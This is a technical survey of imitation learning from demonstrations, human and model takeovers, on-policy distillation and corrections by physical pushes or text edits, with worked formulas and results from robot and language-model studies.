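Another approach turns demonstrations into comparisons. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), the model writes its own answer y′ to a request for which it already has a demonstration y. Training treats the demonstration as the winner:

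$$\mathcal{L} = \log(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad m = \lambda \left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y' \mid x)}\right]$$

Here π_old is the model at the start of the round, and λ is a positive constant that scales the gap. Each answer's probability is divided by its probability under π_old, and the loss falls as this ratio grows for the demonstration compared with the model's own answer. The updated model then writes new answers for the next round. The loss has nearly the same form as in direct preference optimisation, but nobody has to judge the pairs.

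The experiment began with a model already trained by supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. The first round raised its average score on six benchmarks by 2.66 points and the second by another 1.32, while two more passes of ordinary fine-tuning added less than 1%. After the first round, the model performed roughly as well as one trained with direct preference optimisation on about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4.

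The gains shrink as the model's answers approach the quality of the demonstrations. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) points out that when the model's answer is identical to the demonstration, the objective becomes a constant. In the formula above, m is then zero and the loss is log 2 whatever the policy does. Before that point, the model's answer may be better than the demonstration, and training then pushes the model in the wrong direction.

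That risk is smaller when the demonstrator is also the person the model should please. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024) tested a method that likewise ranks a user's demonstrations above the model's own outputs. Participants provided two demonstrations for each of two writing tasks, and found it easier to show what they wanted than to describe it. When they judged the outputs, the method won 68.8% of its comparisons, against 55.5% for supervised fine-tuning and 46.9% for prompts they had written and refined themselves.

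### Demonstrations first, comparisons second

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues also combined demonstrations with human comparisons in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They first trained agents on recordings of human play, then used people's choices between clips to learn a reward. The combination beat imitation alone in seven of nine games.

In robotics, Bıyık describes using expert demonstrations to set the robot's starting probabilities for different rewards. In the mug example, the robot would start with the 88% probability that one demonstration gave the laptop hypothesis, then update it using comparisons. The robot asks the question whose answer it expects to reveal the most about the reward. Bıyık reports that choosing questions this way made learning from comparisons about ten times as data-efficient as earlier methods.

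The best-known language model example is InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022). Its supervised fine-tuning used demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. For the reward model, people ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gives six to 36 pairs, for a total of roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons.

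Demonstrations come first because comparisons depend on the quality of the attempts. If an untrained arm drops a mug twice, choosing the better attempt reveals little about how to carry it. Bıyık notes that each comparison provides only a little information, so a robot may need many more comparisons than demonstrations. Once the policy is competent, it can learn things from comparisons that it didn't learn from the demonstrations. Kaufmann and colleagues add that feedback can keep a policy cloned from demonstrations from overfitting to them.

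### Who produces the demonstrations now

Robot developers still rely on people to demonstrate tasks. Xiaomi's model learned from more than 100,000 hours of demonstrations, which would take 50 people a year of full-time work to record. In most of the demonstrations, people used handheld grippers fitted with sensors instead of a robot, because controlling real robots remotely is slow, costly and limited by the hardware. Remote control is still the dominant method, according to *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*.

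Robot data plays a larger part in the model's post-training, which used about 10,000 hours of demonstrations. More than 7,200 of these hours came from the company's own robots, which supplied 85% of the training examples. The model then learned four difficult new tasks from an average of less than ten hours of data per task, and it succeeded in 75% of attempts.

Other models now write many of the demonstrations used to train language models. The self-play experiment used a subset of UltraChat, a collection of about 1.4 million dialogues that OpenAI's models generated. *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023) describes about 20,000 demonstrations made by a model playing both the user and the assistant, with a reward model picking the best of several replies. Fanconi and colleagues used school maths solutions written by people, and medical and general science ones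 written by models. Doctors checked the medical set. Developers also train on answers that a model has rewritten after a critique. There doesn't seem to be a reliable figure for the share of demonstrations across the industry that models write.

The difference comes partly from who can do the task. A strong language model can write a good email about a late delivery in seconds, and a weaker model can learn from it. Robots usually have no equivalent teacher, because a policy that could already carry the mug safely in any kitchen would be the one the developers were trying to build. A person has to perform each demonstration in real time, often with special equipment. Models can still help by describing the recordings in words, and one described all of Xiaomi's handheld recordings in about two weeks.

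Pre-training makes an even bigger difference. Wulfmeier and colleagues count it as imitation too, because it trains a model to predict what people wrote. An apology or explanation posted online serves as a demonstration, even if the writer didn't intend it as one. By the time supervised fine-tuning starts, the model has seen a vast number of these demonstrations and mainly needs to learn which kind of writing to produce.

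The web has no comparable record of how to move a robot's joints. A vision-language-action model starts with some information about what mugs and laptops are, but it has to learn the movements from demonstrations. The closest equivalent to web text is therefore Xiaomi's 100,000 hours of handheld recordings, which the company calls pre-training data. In Xiaomi's tests on up to 20,000 hours, adding data improved the model's predictions more than making the model bigger did.

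## What happened to interventions during a task?

Covariate shift is a problem for cloned policies because, once a robot's arm drifts a few centimetres off the teacher's route, the training data has no examples of how to get back. Interventions provide those examples because the teacher acts in situations the learner reached by itself. Robot researchers have long trained policies on interventions, but language model developers had little use for them until their models began to work through long tasks. In the language model studies described below, the teacher is another model.

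### How small mistakes add up

Suppose a cloned policy departs from the teacher's choice with probability ε in the situations the teacher would reach. Over a task of T steps, we might expect about Tε mistakes. But Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that there can be as many as T²ε. The first mistake can take the policy somewhere unfamiliar, where its error rate is no longer ε. In the worst case, it gets every remaining step wrong. Multiplying the chance of a first mistake at each step by the number of steps left, and adding up the results, gives roughly T²ε/2. The general bound is:

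$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

J is the total cost of running a policy for T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and π* is the teacher's policy. On some tasks the extra cost grows with the square of T, so a better proof couldn't rule out this growth.

Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a model learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use must rely on its own previous prediction. If the model's error rate in training is one in a thousand, their formula gives about 4.7 mistakes in a sequence of 100 items, compared with 0.1 at the training error rate. For 200 items it gives about 17.7, so doubling the length almost quadruples the mistakes.

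### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner acts, and the teacher says what they would have done in each situation that comes up:

1. The teacher demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the demonstrations.
2. The learner attempts the task, sometimes sharing control with the teacher.
3. The teacher gives the action they would have taken in every situation that came up, whoever was in control at the time.
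4. The developer adds these answers to all the earlier data and retrains the policy on the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for several rounds, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In round i, the policy in control is a mixture:

$$\pi_i = \beta_i \pi^* + (1 - \beta_i)\hat{\pi}_i$$

Here π̂ᵢ is the learner's current policy, and βᵢ is the probability that the teacher controls a given time step. βᵢ starts at 1, so the teacher provides the demonstrations in step 1, and it shrinks in later rounds. Sharing control keeps a poor early policy out of situations that a better one would never reach. Ross and colleagues found that giving the learner full control right after the first round often works best in practice.

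If the arm drifts over the keyboard in its first attempt, the teacher's answer for that moment might be "up and to the left". The next policy then has an example of how to get away from the keyboard. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies:

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \leq J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

ε_N is the lowest error rate that any single policy could achieve across the situations visited in all N rounds, and the last term doesn't grow with T. The key quantity is u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. When the teacher can put things right within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. With 100 steps, an error rate of one in a thousand and a u of 3, the middle term is 0.3, compared with 10 in the bound for plain cloning. But no teacher can recover from a dropped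 mug. In tasks with mistakes like that, u can be as large as T, and the square comes back. The error rate may also rise, because the policy now has to handle more kinds of situation.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros. with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. A program can easily label every moment of an attempt, but a person would have to say how they would move the controls at each moment while something else is driving, without seeing the effect of their answers.

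### Letting the person decide when to step in

In human-gated DAgger, or HG-DAgger (2019), a person watches the robot and takes over when they think it needs help. The robot then learns from what the person did while in control. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the original DAgger, which needs a person available at all times to label the robot's states. The paper also describes ThriftyDAgger, which uses a risk budget to decide when the person takes over, and methods that give the corrective parts of an attempt extra weight in training.

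Human gating, in which a person decides when to take over, is more practical than DAgger but loses some of its theoretical support. DAgger's guarantee assumes a label for every situation visited. A person who takes over when the arm is already above the keyboard provides no label for the earlier step that sent it there.

Besides its timing, a takeover can give the learner a comparison between what the robot was about to do and what the person did instead, if the robot records its plan.

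When a person only presses stop, the robot has no recovery to copy. The stop indicates that the attempt was going badly, but not which earlier step caused the problem or how to fix it. Zhao and colleagues mention methods that treat an intervention as information about reward. One simple version gives the robot a penalty at the step where the person intervened. Reinforcement learning then lowers the value of situations that tend to lead to an intervention. Over many trips, the arm could learn by trial and error to go round the laptop, without anyone showing it the route.

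Stops also hide what would have happened next. If a nervous teacher stops every trip that comes within 20 centimetres of the laptop, the robot will learn to stay that far away without ever testing whether 10 centimetres would have been safe.

### Takeovers on today's robots

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, describe RECAP, a method from the company Physical Intelligence that trains on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and takeovers together. A person marks each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an expert operator watches and takes over when necessary. A *value function*, a network that predicts how many steps remain until success, is then used to calculate the *advantage* of each action:

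$$A(o_t, a_t) = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

The reward r is −1 for each step before the end, o is what the robot observes, and V is minus the predicted number of steps remaining. N is 50, which is one second of movement. Suppose the value function predicts 200 remaining steps now and 140 a second later. Before any rescaling, the advantage is −50 − 140 + 200 = 10, because the prediction fell by 60 steps in 50 steps. If the second prediction were 190 instead, the advantage would be −40.

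Actions whose advantage is above a threshold get the text label "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The policy trains on all of them with the label as an extra input, so it can learn from bad attempts without copying them. When the policy runs on the robot, the label is set to positive. The operator's actions always get the positive label in training, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always give good corrections.

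RECAP was tested on making espresso, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes for a factory. Compared with the same model after demonstrations alone, it more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. It's unclear how much the takeovers contributed, because the tests with and without them used different tasks. Box assembly used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with takeovers in each of two rounds. Its completion rate fell after the first round but ended at twice its starting level. Folding T-shirts and shorts used only unaided attempts, 300 per round, and its completion rate still rose by 50%. In another test without takeovers, the robot learned to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up in 97% of attempts, after two rounds of 600 attempts each.

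Amin and colleagues use takeovers only to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions that it might not find by itself. Taking over disrupts the task, even experts vary in how well they do it, and takeovers can't improve subtle things such as overall speed. The robot learns those from its own attempts.

The assumption that experts give good corrections is especially doubtful for humanoid robots. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, describes a takeover in which a supervisor pauses the robot while an operator in a VR headset tries to match its pose with their own body and hands. After taking control, even a skilled operator may hesitate or pull the hand back while getting used to the robot's position, and a policy that copies the whole takeover learns that hesitation too.

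ROVE therefore separates the operator's period of adjustment from the recovery that follows. It puts a penalty equal to 500 steps at the end of the adjustment, so the value function treats everything before that point as leading to a failure. It also weights its predictions toward the better outcomes seen from each situation. Training multiplies the squared error by τ when an outcome is better than predicted and by 1 − τ when it is worse. Suppose half the recoveries from some position take 100 steps and half take 300. With τ at 0.5 the predicted value is −200, the average, but with τ at 0.9 it is −120. Slow, hesitant actions then look worse because the prediction they are compared with is closer to a good recovery than to an average one.

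The researchers ran 20 trials of wiping marks off a whiteboard and 30 of putting bread in a toaster. Over three rounds of training, success rose from 9 to 16 trials on the whiteboard and from 17 to 26 on the toaster. Human-gated DAgger did worse on both tasks than a policy trained only on demonstrations, and often hesitated. With the other settings equal, whiteboard success fell from 65% to 50% when the penalty was moved to the start of the takeover, but that is a difference of only three trials and could easily be chance.

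Another way to avoid a hesitant start is to set up the failure deliberately. In *CARE*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded how far off the robot's grasps and placements were when it failed in 100 preliminary runs. They created new failures with similar errors, and people demonstrated how to recover from each one by remote control. On four tasks with real two-armed robots, CARE's success rate was on average 15.9 points higher than that of policies trained on the same number of ordinary demonstrations. But CARE also includes a monitor that detects failures and triggers a recovery, so the demonstrations don't account for the whole gain.

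### Copying only the consistent part

A person's corrections can also be reliable in one respect and erratic in another. In Zhao and colleagues' method, BEE, a vision-language-action model proposes a short run of movements and a smaller policy adjusts it. A separate model learns from takeovers how a person would change each proposal, and how much that change varies in each direction of movement. Reinforcement learning then improves the smaller policy, within a limit on how far it may depart from the predicted correction:

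$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} \frac{(a_j - \hat{a}_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2} \leq c$$

The policy's movement in dimension j is aⱼ, the predicted correction is âⱼ, and σⱼ measures how much people's corrections vary. D is the number of dimensions and c is the limit. Suppose people lift the mug to almost the same height every time, with a σ of 1 centimetre, but vary more in how far they move it sideways, with a σ of 4 centimetres. A 2-centimetre departure from the predicted correction then adds 4 to the sum if it is in height, but only 0.25 if it is sideways. The policy therefore has to match people's corrections closely in height but has more freedom in how far it moves sideways around the laptop.

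Each success rate in this table comes from 60 trials:

| Method | Phone charging | Snack hanging | Cloth aligning | Bowl placing (simulated) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 90.0% | 0.0% | 36.7% | 28.3% | 38.8% |
| DSRL, which has no way to use corrections | 93.3% | 13.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% | 42.1% |
| RLT, which stores corrections in place of the robot's proposals | 58.3% | 21.7% | 73.3% | 76.7% | 57.5% |
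| BEE | 100.0% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 91.2% |

Every method practiced for 90 episodes on each real task and 45 in simulation. Much of BEE's lead over RLT comes from snack hanging, where the robot hangs a soft packet by the hole in its packaging. On phone charging, RLT reached 96.7% with about three times as much data, so BEE's advantage there is mainly that it learns faster. The scores for phone charging and cloth aligning cover only the final, precise part of the task. BEE still needed plenty of help, with the operator controlling about 65% of the steps during training on cloth aligning.

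Zhao and colleagues also tried DAgger on phone charging, adding the operator's corrections to the data and imitating them. Success fell from 90% to 63.3%. In *ROVE*, too, copying takeovers left the policy worse than it was at the start. Both groups were promoting an alternative, so they may not have tuned DAgger as carefully as their own method. Still, the results are compatible with Ross and colleagues' theory. If people correct the same situation differently each time, no single policy can match all the corrections, and the error rate in the bound stays high.

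### When the expert is another language model

A language model agent works through a task in many turns, calling tools and reading the results. Fixing a bug can take up to 80 turns, and everything the agent has written stays in its context. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared the trajectories of weaker "student" models with those of stronger "expert" models and found that covariate shift got worse as a task went on.

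In an *on-policy expert correction*, the student starts the task and the expert takes over at a random turn among roughly the first 30. The software rewrites the history in the expert's usual format, without mentioning that another model wrote it, and the expert finishes the task. In one example, the student failed to find a bug in 29 turns, and the expert then found it, fixed it and tested the repair. Lauffer and colleagues kept only the attempts that passed all the tests, and trained the student only on the expert's turns. They also removed attempts with long repetitive stretches, such as 20 file-reading commands in a row, because training on these could badly damage the model even when the final answer was correct.

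The 7-billion-parameter student learned from an open 32-billion-parameter model, and the 32-billion-parameter student learned from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from GitHub, expert corrections improved results by 14% for the smaller student and 13% for the larger, relative to imitating complete expert attempts.

The absolute scores on this benchmark are less useful. Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September 2026, on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, after an OpenAI audit found tests that reject correct solutions and evidence that models had seen some of the problems in training. Small differences in setup also affect scores. One existing 32-billion-parameter model scored 40.2% according to its developers but 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues ran it. Lauffer and colleagues' own model scored 40.0%. Only comparisons under the same conditions are much help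 in judging a training method.

Unlike DAgger, this method has the expert finish the task instead of labelling every step the learner takes. Tests can then check the result, but the method loses DAgger's guarantee. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), Li, Qiang and colleagues trace the pattern to AggreVaTe, an algorithm introduced in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014).

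They tested that approach alongside one closer to the original DAgger. In the closer version, a random draw decides whether the student or the teacher acts on each turn, and the teacher acts less often as training continues. The teacher also supplies an action for every turn, including those the student controls, and the student trains on these actions. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher, a 4-billion-parameter student trained this way solved 27.3% of SWE-bench Verified, and an 8-billion-parameter student solved 29.8%. Those scores were 3.9 and 3.6 points above the best competing method, on-policy distillation. On 100 problems held out from the training collection, the smaller student led by one problem and the larger by three. The version in which the teacher finishes the task performed roughly as well as on-policy distillation.

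### On-policy distillation

*On-policy distillation* is a close relative of DAgger. The student writes the whole attempt, and the teacher gives the probability that it would have written each token itself. In the form Li and colleagues used, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}\right]$$

Here y is the student's text and s_t is everything in its context before token t. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.1, writing that token adds log 5, or about 1.6, to the loss. If the teacher gave it 0.9, writing it subtracts about 0.6. Averaged over everything the student might write, the loss is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities.

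DAgger and on-policy distillation both give guidance at every step, in situations that the student helped to create. In DAgger the student copies what the teacher would have done, while in distillation it learns how likely the teacher would have been to do what the student did. Li and colleagues' comparison also includes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning:

| Method | Who acts during the attempt | Whose actions the student trains on | Weight given to each action |
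|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Teacher | Teacher's | Equal |
| DAgger | Student and teacher | Teacher's | Equal |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Student's | Higher if the teacher finds the action likelier than the student does |
| Reinforcement learning | Student | Student's | Higher if the action led to a better result than expected |

Li and colleagues cite the technical report on Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, among work on on-policy distillation. They also point out two weaknesses of the method. It needs the teacher's token probabilities, so the teacher can't be a closed model that doesn't provide them. And a weak student goes wrong early in a long task, so the teacher grades steps in attempts that have already failed. DAgger avoids the second problem by having the teacher take most of the turns at first.

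### Starting from the worst draft

Developers can also choose where the teacher steps in. In *LLM4Cov*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a student model to write programs that test computer chip designs in simulation. The student writes several drafts, and the simulator measures how much of the design each one exercises. The teacher then writes repairs for the worst draft, and the student trains on the repair that most improves that draft. As the student gets better, it starts to write the repairs itself.

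The resulting 4-billion-parameter model passed 69.2% of the benchmark, 5.3 points more than its teacher. It learned only from repairs that the simulator had confirmed, and later from its own repairs. It would have had little chance of surpassing its teacher by copying the teacher's average work.

Trying several repairs from the same point is harder with a robot than with text or code. A developer can copy a draft or codebase, let the expert start from it many times, and keep the best result. With a robot, someone has to put a dropped mug back where it was before each new attempt, which is why Xiao and colleagues had to set up their failures physically.

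### Why long tasks made the difference

Most mistakes in a text are easy to recover from. An awkward opening sentence doesn't stop the next one from giving the right delivery date, so u in DAgger's bound, the most that one mistake can add to the total loss, is small. The T²ε bound is much larger, because even an email has hundreds of steps if each token counts as one. The person can also wait for the draft to finish, then edit it or ask for another, so there is little to gain from interrupting.

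Standard language model training had also already addressed much of the problem, because its comparisons and reinforcement learning use on-policy data, which a robot policy trained only on demonstrations doesn't get.

Mistakes do more harm in long agent tasks. An agent that edits the wrong file changes the starting point for every later turn. If it chooses correctly on 98% of turns and can't recover from an error, it has only a 20% chance of getting through 80 turns. Reinforcement learning on the final test result gives it one score for all 80 turns, while an expert who takes over shows it what to do on each turn that follows. Some actions also can't be undone. If the agent issues a refund before writing to the customer, editing the email won't reverse the refund.

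In Lauffer's, Li's and Zhang's studies, however, the expert is always a model. They show that DAgger's method works for language model agents, but they don't test human takeovers. A programmer who took over at turn 30 would first have to read the previous 29 turns, and might hesitate just as the humanoid's operator did. They might also fix the bug in an editor instead of with the agent's commands, and someone would then have to translate the fix into actions the agent could copy. An expert model can read the history in seconds and already works through commands.

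Some takeovers will still require people. A stronger model can show a weaker one how to find a bug, but it has no information about how a particular company wants to handle a late order unless someone has provided it.

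## Do text edits work like physical corrections?

In a takeover, the teacher replaces the learner's actions with their own. When a person pushes a robot arm or edits a draft, they change only part of a path the learner has already planned or an email it has already written. The result is better than the learner's original, though not necessarily the best possible. Some methods for learning from pushes and from edits are nearly the same. But an edit may add facts that the assistant had no access to, and training the assistant to copy such edits teaches it to make things up.

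### From a push to a reward

A conventional robot treats a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the usual method, the arm gives way like a spring and then returns to its planned path. If that path crosses a laptop, the person has to hold the arm away until it has passed. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* that people push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so a push is evidence about the reward. Their robot updates its estimate of the reward as it moves and replans its path.

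The robot first estimates the path the person wanted, which is the grounding step for a push. It bends the planned path ξ_R into a new path ξ_H:

$$\xi_H = \xi_R + \mu A^{-1} U_H$$

U_H is the force of the push at the current moment and zero at all other times, and μ sets how far a given force bends the path. The matrix A links each point on the path to its neighbours, so the bend spreads out smoothly while the two ends stay where they are. Suppose there are three points between the ends. If the push moves the middle one by 10 centimetres, then with one standard choice of A, the points on either side move by 5 centimetres. If A didn't link the points, only the middle one would move, leaving a spike in the path.

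The robot then adds up the features of each path and shifts its reward weights by the difference:

$$\hat{\theta}_{t+1} = \hat{\theta}_t + \alpha\left(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\right)$$

Φ gives a path's feature totals, θ̂ is the robot's current estimate of the weights, and α is the step size. Suppose the robot is learning weights for two features, the mug's distance from the laptop and its height above the desk. Both weights start at zero, and a separate fixed weight keeps trips short. The planned path has totals of 4 for distance and 6 for height. The teacher pushes the arm sideways, which bends the path and changes the totals to 7 and 6. With α at 0.1, the new weights are 0.3 for distance and 0 for height. The robot replans with these weights and stays away from the laptop after the teacher lets go. It would also avoid a second laptop further along the desk without another push.

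The rule comes from the Boltzmann model of choice, with a penalty for the person's effort. A full Bayesian update would take too long while the arm is moving, so the robot keeps only its best estimate of the weights. It looks for weights that put the bent paths as far as possible above the planned ones, without straying too far from where it started:

$$\hat{\theta}_{t+1} = \arg\max_\theta \; \sum_{k=0}^{t} \theta \cdot \left(\Phi(\xi_H^k) - \Phi(\xi_R^k)\right) - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert\theta - \hat{\theta}_0\rVert^2$$

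Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the update rule.

A simpler robot could follow the path changed by a person's push without learning anything about the reward. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues simulated this robot and one that learns the reward from corrections, each carrying coffee near a laptop. The learning robot avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections. The simpler one needed more because each push changed its path only locally.

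Bajcsy and colleagues also tested learning from pushes with ten people and a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup. In three tasks, the arm began by tilting the cup, carrying it too high above the table, or passing over a laptop. The researchers showed participants the desired path and asked them to correct the arm with as little pushing as possible. Each person did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with one under impedance control. They used significantly less force on the learning robot and spent less time pushing it, and it performed the tasks better. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 and the other robot's at 1.7. But they didn't find it more predictable. One participant said that after a hard push, "sometimes it would seem to fall into another mode".

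This was an easy test for the learning robot. Its reward had only two features, path length and one specific to the task, so it was very unlikely to infer the wrong purpose for a push.

### When a push changes more than the person meant

Suppose the teacher's sideways push also lowers the mug a little, so the bent path has totals of 7 for distance and 5 for height. The new weights are 0.3 and −0.1. These weights make the robot carry the mug low, and the teacher has to push it back up. Teachers can easily make this kind of mistake with a seven-jointed arm.

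Losey and colleagues deal with this by assuming that people mean to change one feature at a time. Their robot scales the features to make the changes comparable, then updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the mug example, distance changed by 3 and height by 1, so the weight for height stays at zero. The teacher can still correct the height with another push.

In one simulation, a person tended to pull the robot's arm towards their own body when trying to lower it. A robot that updated every weight needed correcting at an average of 5.24 time steps per trip, compared with 3.56 for one that updated a single weight.

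Twelve people then tried both rules on a real arm. When the cup's angle and height were both wrong, the one-feature rule learned a reward closer to the true one. When only the height was wrong, it did better on the angle but worse on the height. This may be because the rule learns nothing about height from a clumsy push that tilts the cup more than it lowers it.

In both tasks, the one-feature rule made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants reported less need to undo what the robot had learned. However, they didn't spend significantly less time or force on their corrections, and the paths the arm followed were about equally good overall.

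Both rules treat each push as separate evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) points out that people often need several pushes to correct a robot on an intricate task, and that those pushes are connected.

### Three training signals from one edit

Suppose the assistant drafts an 80-word email about the late order. An employee cuts a repeated 12-word apology from the end and moves an eight-word sentence with the new delivery date from the middle to the top. The company now has a record of the request x, the draft y and the edited email y′. Misra and colleagues describe three ways to train on records like this.

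The edited email can serve as a *target* for supervised fine-tuning, which treats it like a demonstration and maximises the average of log π(y′ | x) over all n records.

The two versions can also form a *preference pair*, with the edited email as the winner. Direct preference optimisation scores each version by how much more probable it is under the policy than under π_ref, the model that wrote the drafts:

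$$s(y) = \beta\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here β is a positive constant. Training maximises the average of log σ(s(y′) − s(y)), where σ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. This raises the edited email's probability relative to the draft's, without assuming that the edited email is a perfect answer.

The amount of editing can also serve as a *cost*. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Cutting the apology takes 12 deletions, and moving the date takes eight deletions and eight insertions. That makes 28, or 0.35 per word of the draft. A cost model f learns to predict these numbers by minimising its squared error:

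$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(x_i, y_i) - c_i\right)^2$$

Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy whose drafts have a low predicted cost. The score s, averaged over the policy's own drafts, serves as a penalty for moving away from π_ref:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\left[\bar{f}(x, y) + s(y)\right]$$

f̄ is a cautious version of the cost model. It takes the highest cost predicted by any model that fits the data about as well as f̂ does, so the policy can't exploit a single model's optimistic guess.

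Edit distance measures how much text changed, which can differ greatly from how much the change mattered. If the staff member had only corrected "Tuesday" to "Wednesday", the edit distance would have been about 0.01 per word, though a customer would mind the wrong day far more than a second apology.

Learning from a preference pair is closest to learning from a push. If an email's reward were a weighted sum of known features, like the robot's, one step of training on the pair would be:

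$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha(1 - p)\left(\Phi(y') - \Phi(y)\right)$$

Here p is the probability that the current weights give to the editor's choice. The push rule is the same except that it lacks the factor 1 − p. After the first sideways push, the bent path scores 0.9 higher than the planned one under the robot's weights, so p is about 0.71. With the factor, training on the same pair again would move the weights by only 29% of a full step. The push rule doesn't need the factor because the robot replans after each push, and the person stops pushing once the path is right.

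### Choosing between the signals

Which signal works best depends partly on how thoroughly people edit. Misra and colleagues assume that a user has at least some probability γ of turning any draft into the ideal answer. They prove that the probability distribution of edited texts is then at most 1 − γ times as far from the ideal distribution as the distribution of drafts was. Editing therefore closes at least 80% of the gap if γ is 0.8, but may close only 10% if γ is 0.1. Training a model to copy the edited texts may not close the rest, even with more data.

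Preference training doesn't have this limitation, but it needs pairs that cover the range of answers the policy might give. It also assumes that edits reveal preferences consistently. Learning from cost needs drafts that are already good often enough and a cost that is simple to predict.

Misra and colleagues ran the summarising test described earlier and a similar one on email writing. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the drafts, and a 32-billion-parameter model simulated the user. The user had a hidden list of preferences for each type of document, such as bullet points and brevity for an encyclopedia page. A thorough user edited the draft to satisfy every preference, while a partial user edited it to satisfy a random selection. For each type of user, the training data contained 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails. The evaluation used 200 new requests, always with the thorough user.

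They left out the cost method because it was difficult to implement. They also tried two ways of combining methods. One trains a single policy on the target and preference objectives together. The other trains separate policies, including the joint one, and chooses among them for each new request. It favours the policy with the lowest average edit cost so far, but still tries the ones it has used less.

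The table shows the average edit cost per word of the draft, so lower is better:

| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Edited text as target | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Joint objective | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
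| Choosing among policies during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Combining the methods greatly improved summaries but not emails, where preference pairs alone did at least as well. The preference objective depends only on the gap between the two versions, so it can improve while the edited text becomes less probable. Adding the target objective counteracts this, which may explain the gain on summaries. Policies trained on preference pairs or the joint objective also tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, and Misra and colleagues trimmed the repeats before scoring.

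Choosing among policies is a way to avoid a bad result without knowing how people will edit. In the table, it trails the best method in any column by at most about 0.08, compared with 0.15 for the joint objective, 0.57 for targets and 0.87 for preference pairs. But Misra and colleagues report a worst gap of about 0.16 for both combinations, so the case for preferring one to the other is weak. The main results were similar when a different model simulated the user in the test. All the users were language models following short lists of style preferences, so the experiment doesn't show how well the methods handle the variety of edits people make.

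### Describing the preference in words

The robot has an explicit estimate of what the person cares about, but these methods change the policy without forming one. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, the earlier work that supplied the two tasks, describes a similar estimate for text, expressed in words instead of numerical weights.

After a user makes a substantial edit, a language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain it, such as "concise, with bullet points". The system stores this description with a numerical representation of the request. For each new request, the system finds the most similar past requests, merges their descriptions and adds the result to the prompt. The model's parameters don't change, so the company doesn't need to fine-tune a separate model for every user. Users can also read the description and correct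 it.

GPT-4 both wrote the drafts and simulated the user, over 200 requests for each task. Compared with a system that learned nothing, the best version reduced total edit distance by 31% on summaries and 73% on emails. Putting past drafts and their edits directly into the prompt helped with summaries but made little difference for emails. Using one general description of the user's preferences for every kind of document made summaries worse than not learning, because the simulated user wanted one kind summarized as a children's story and another as bullet points.

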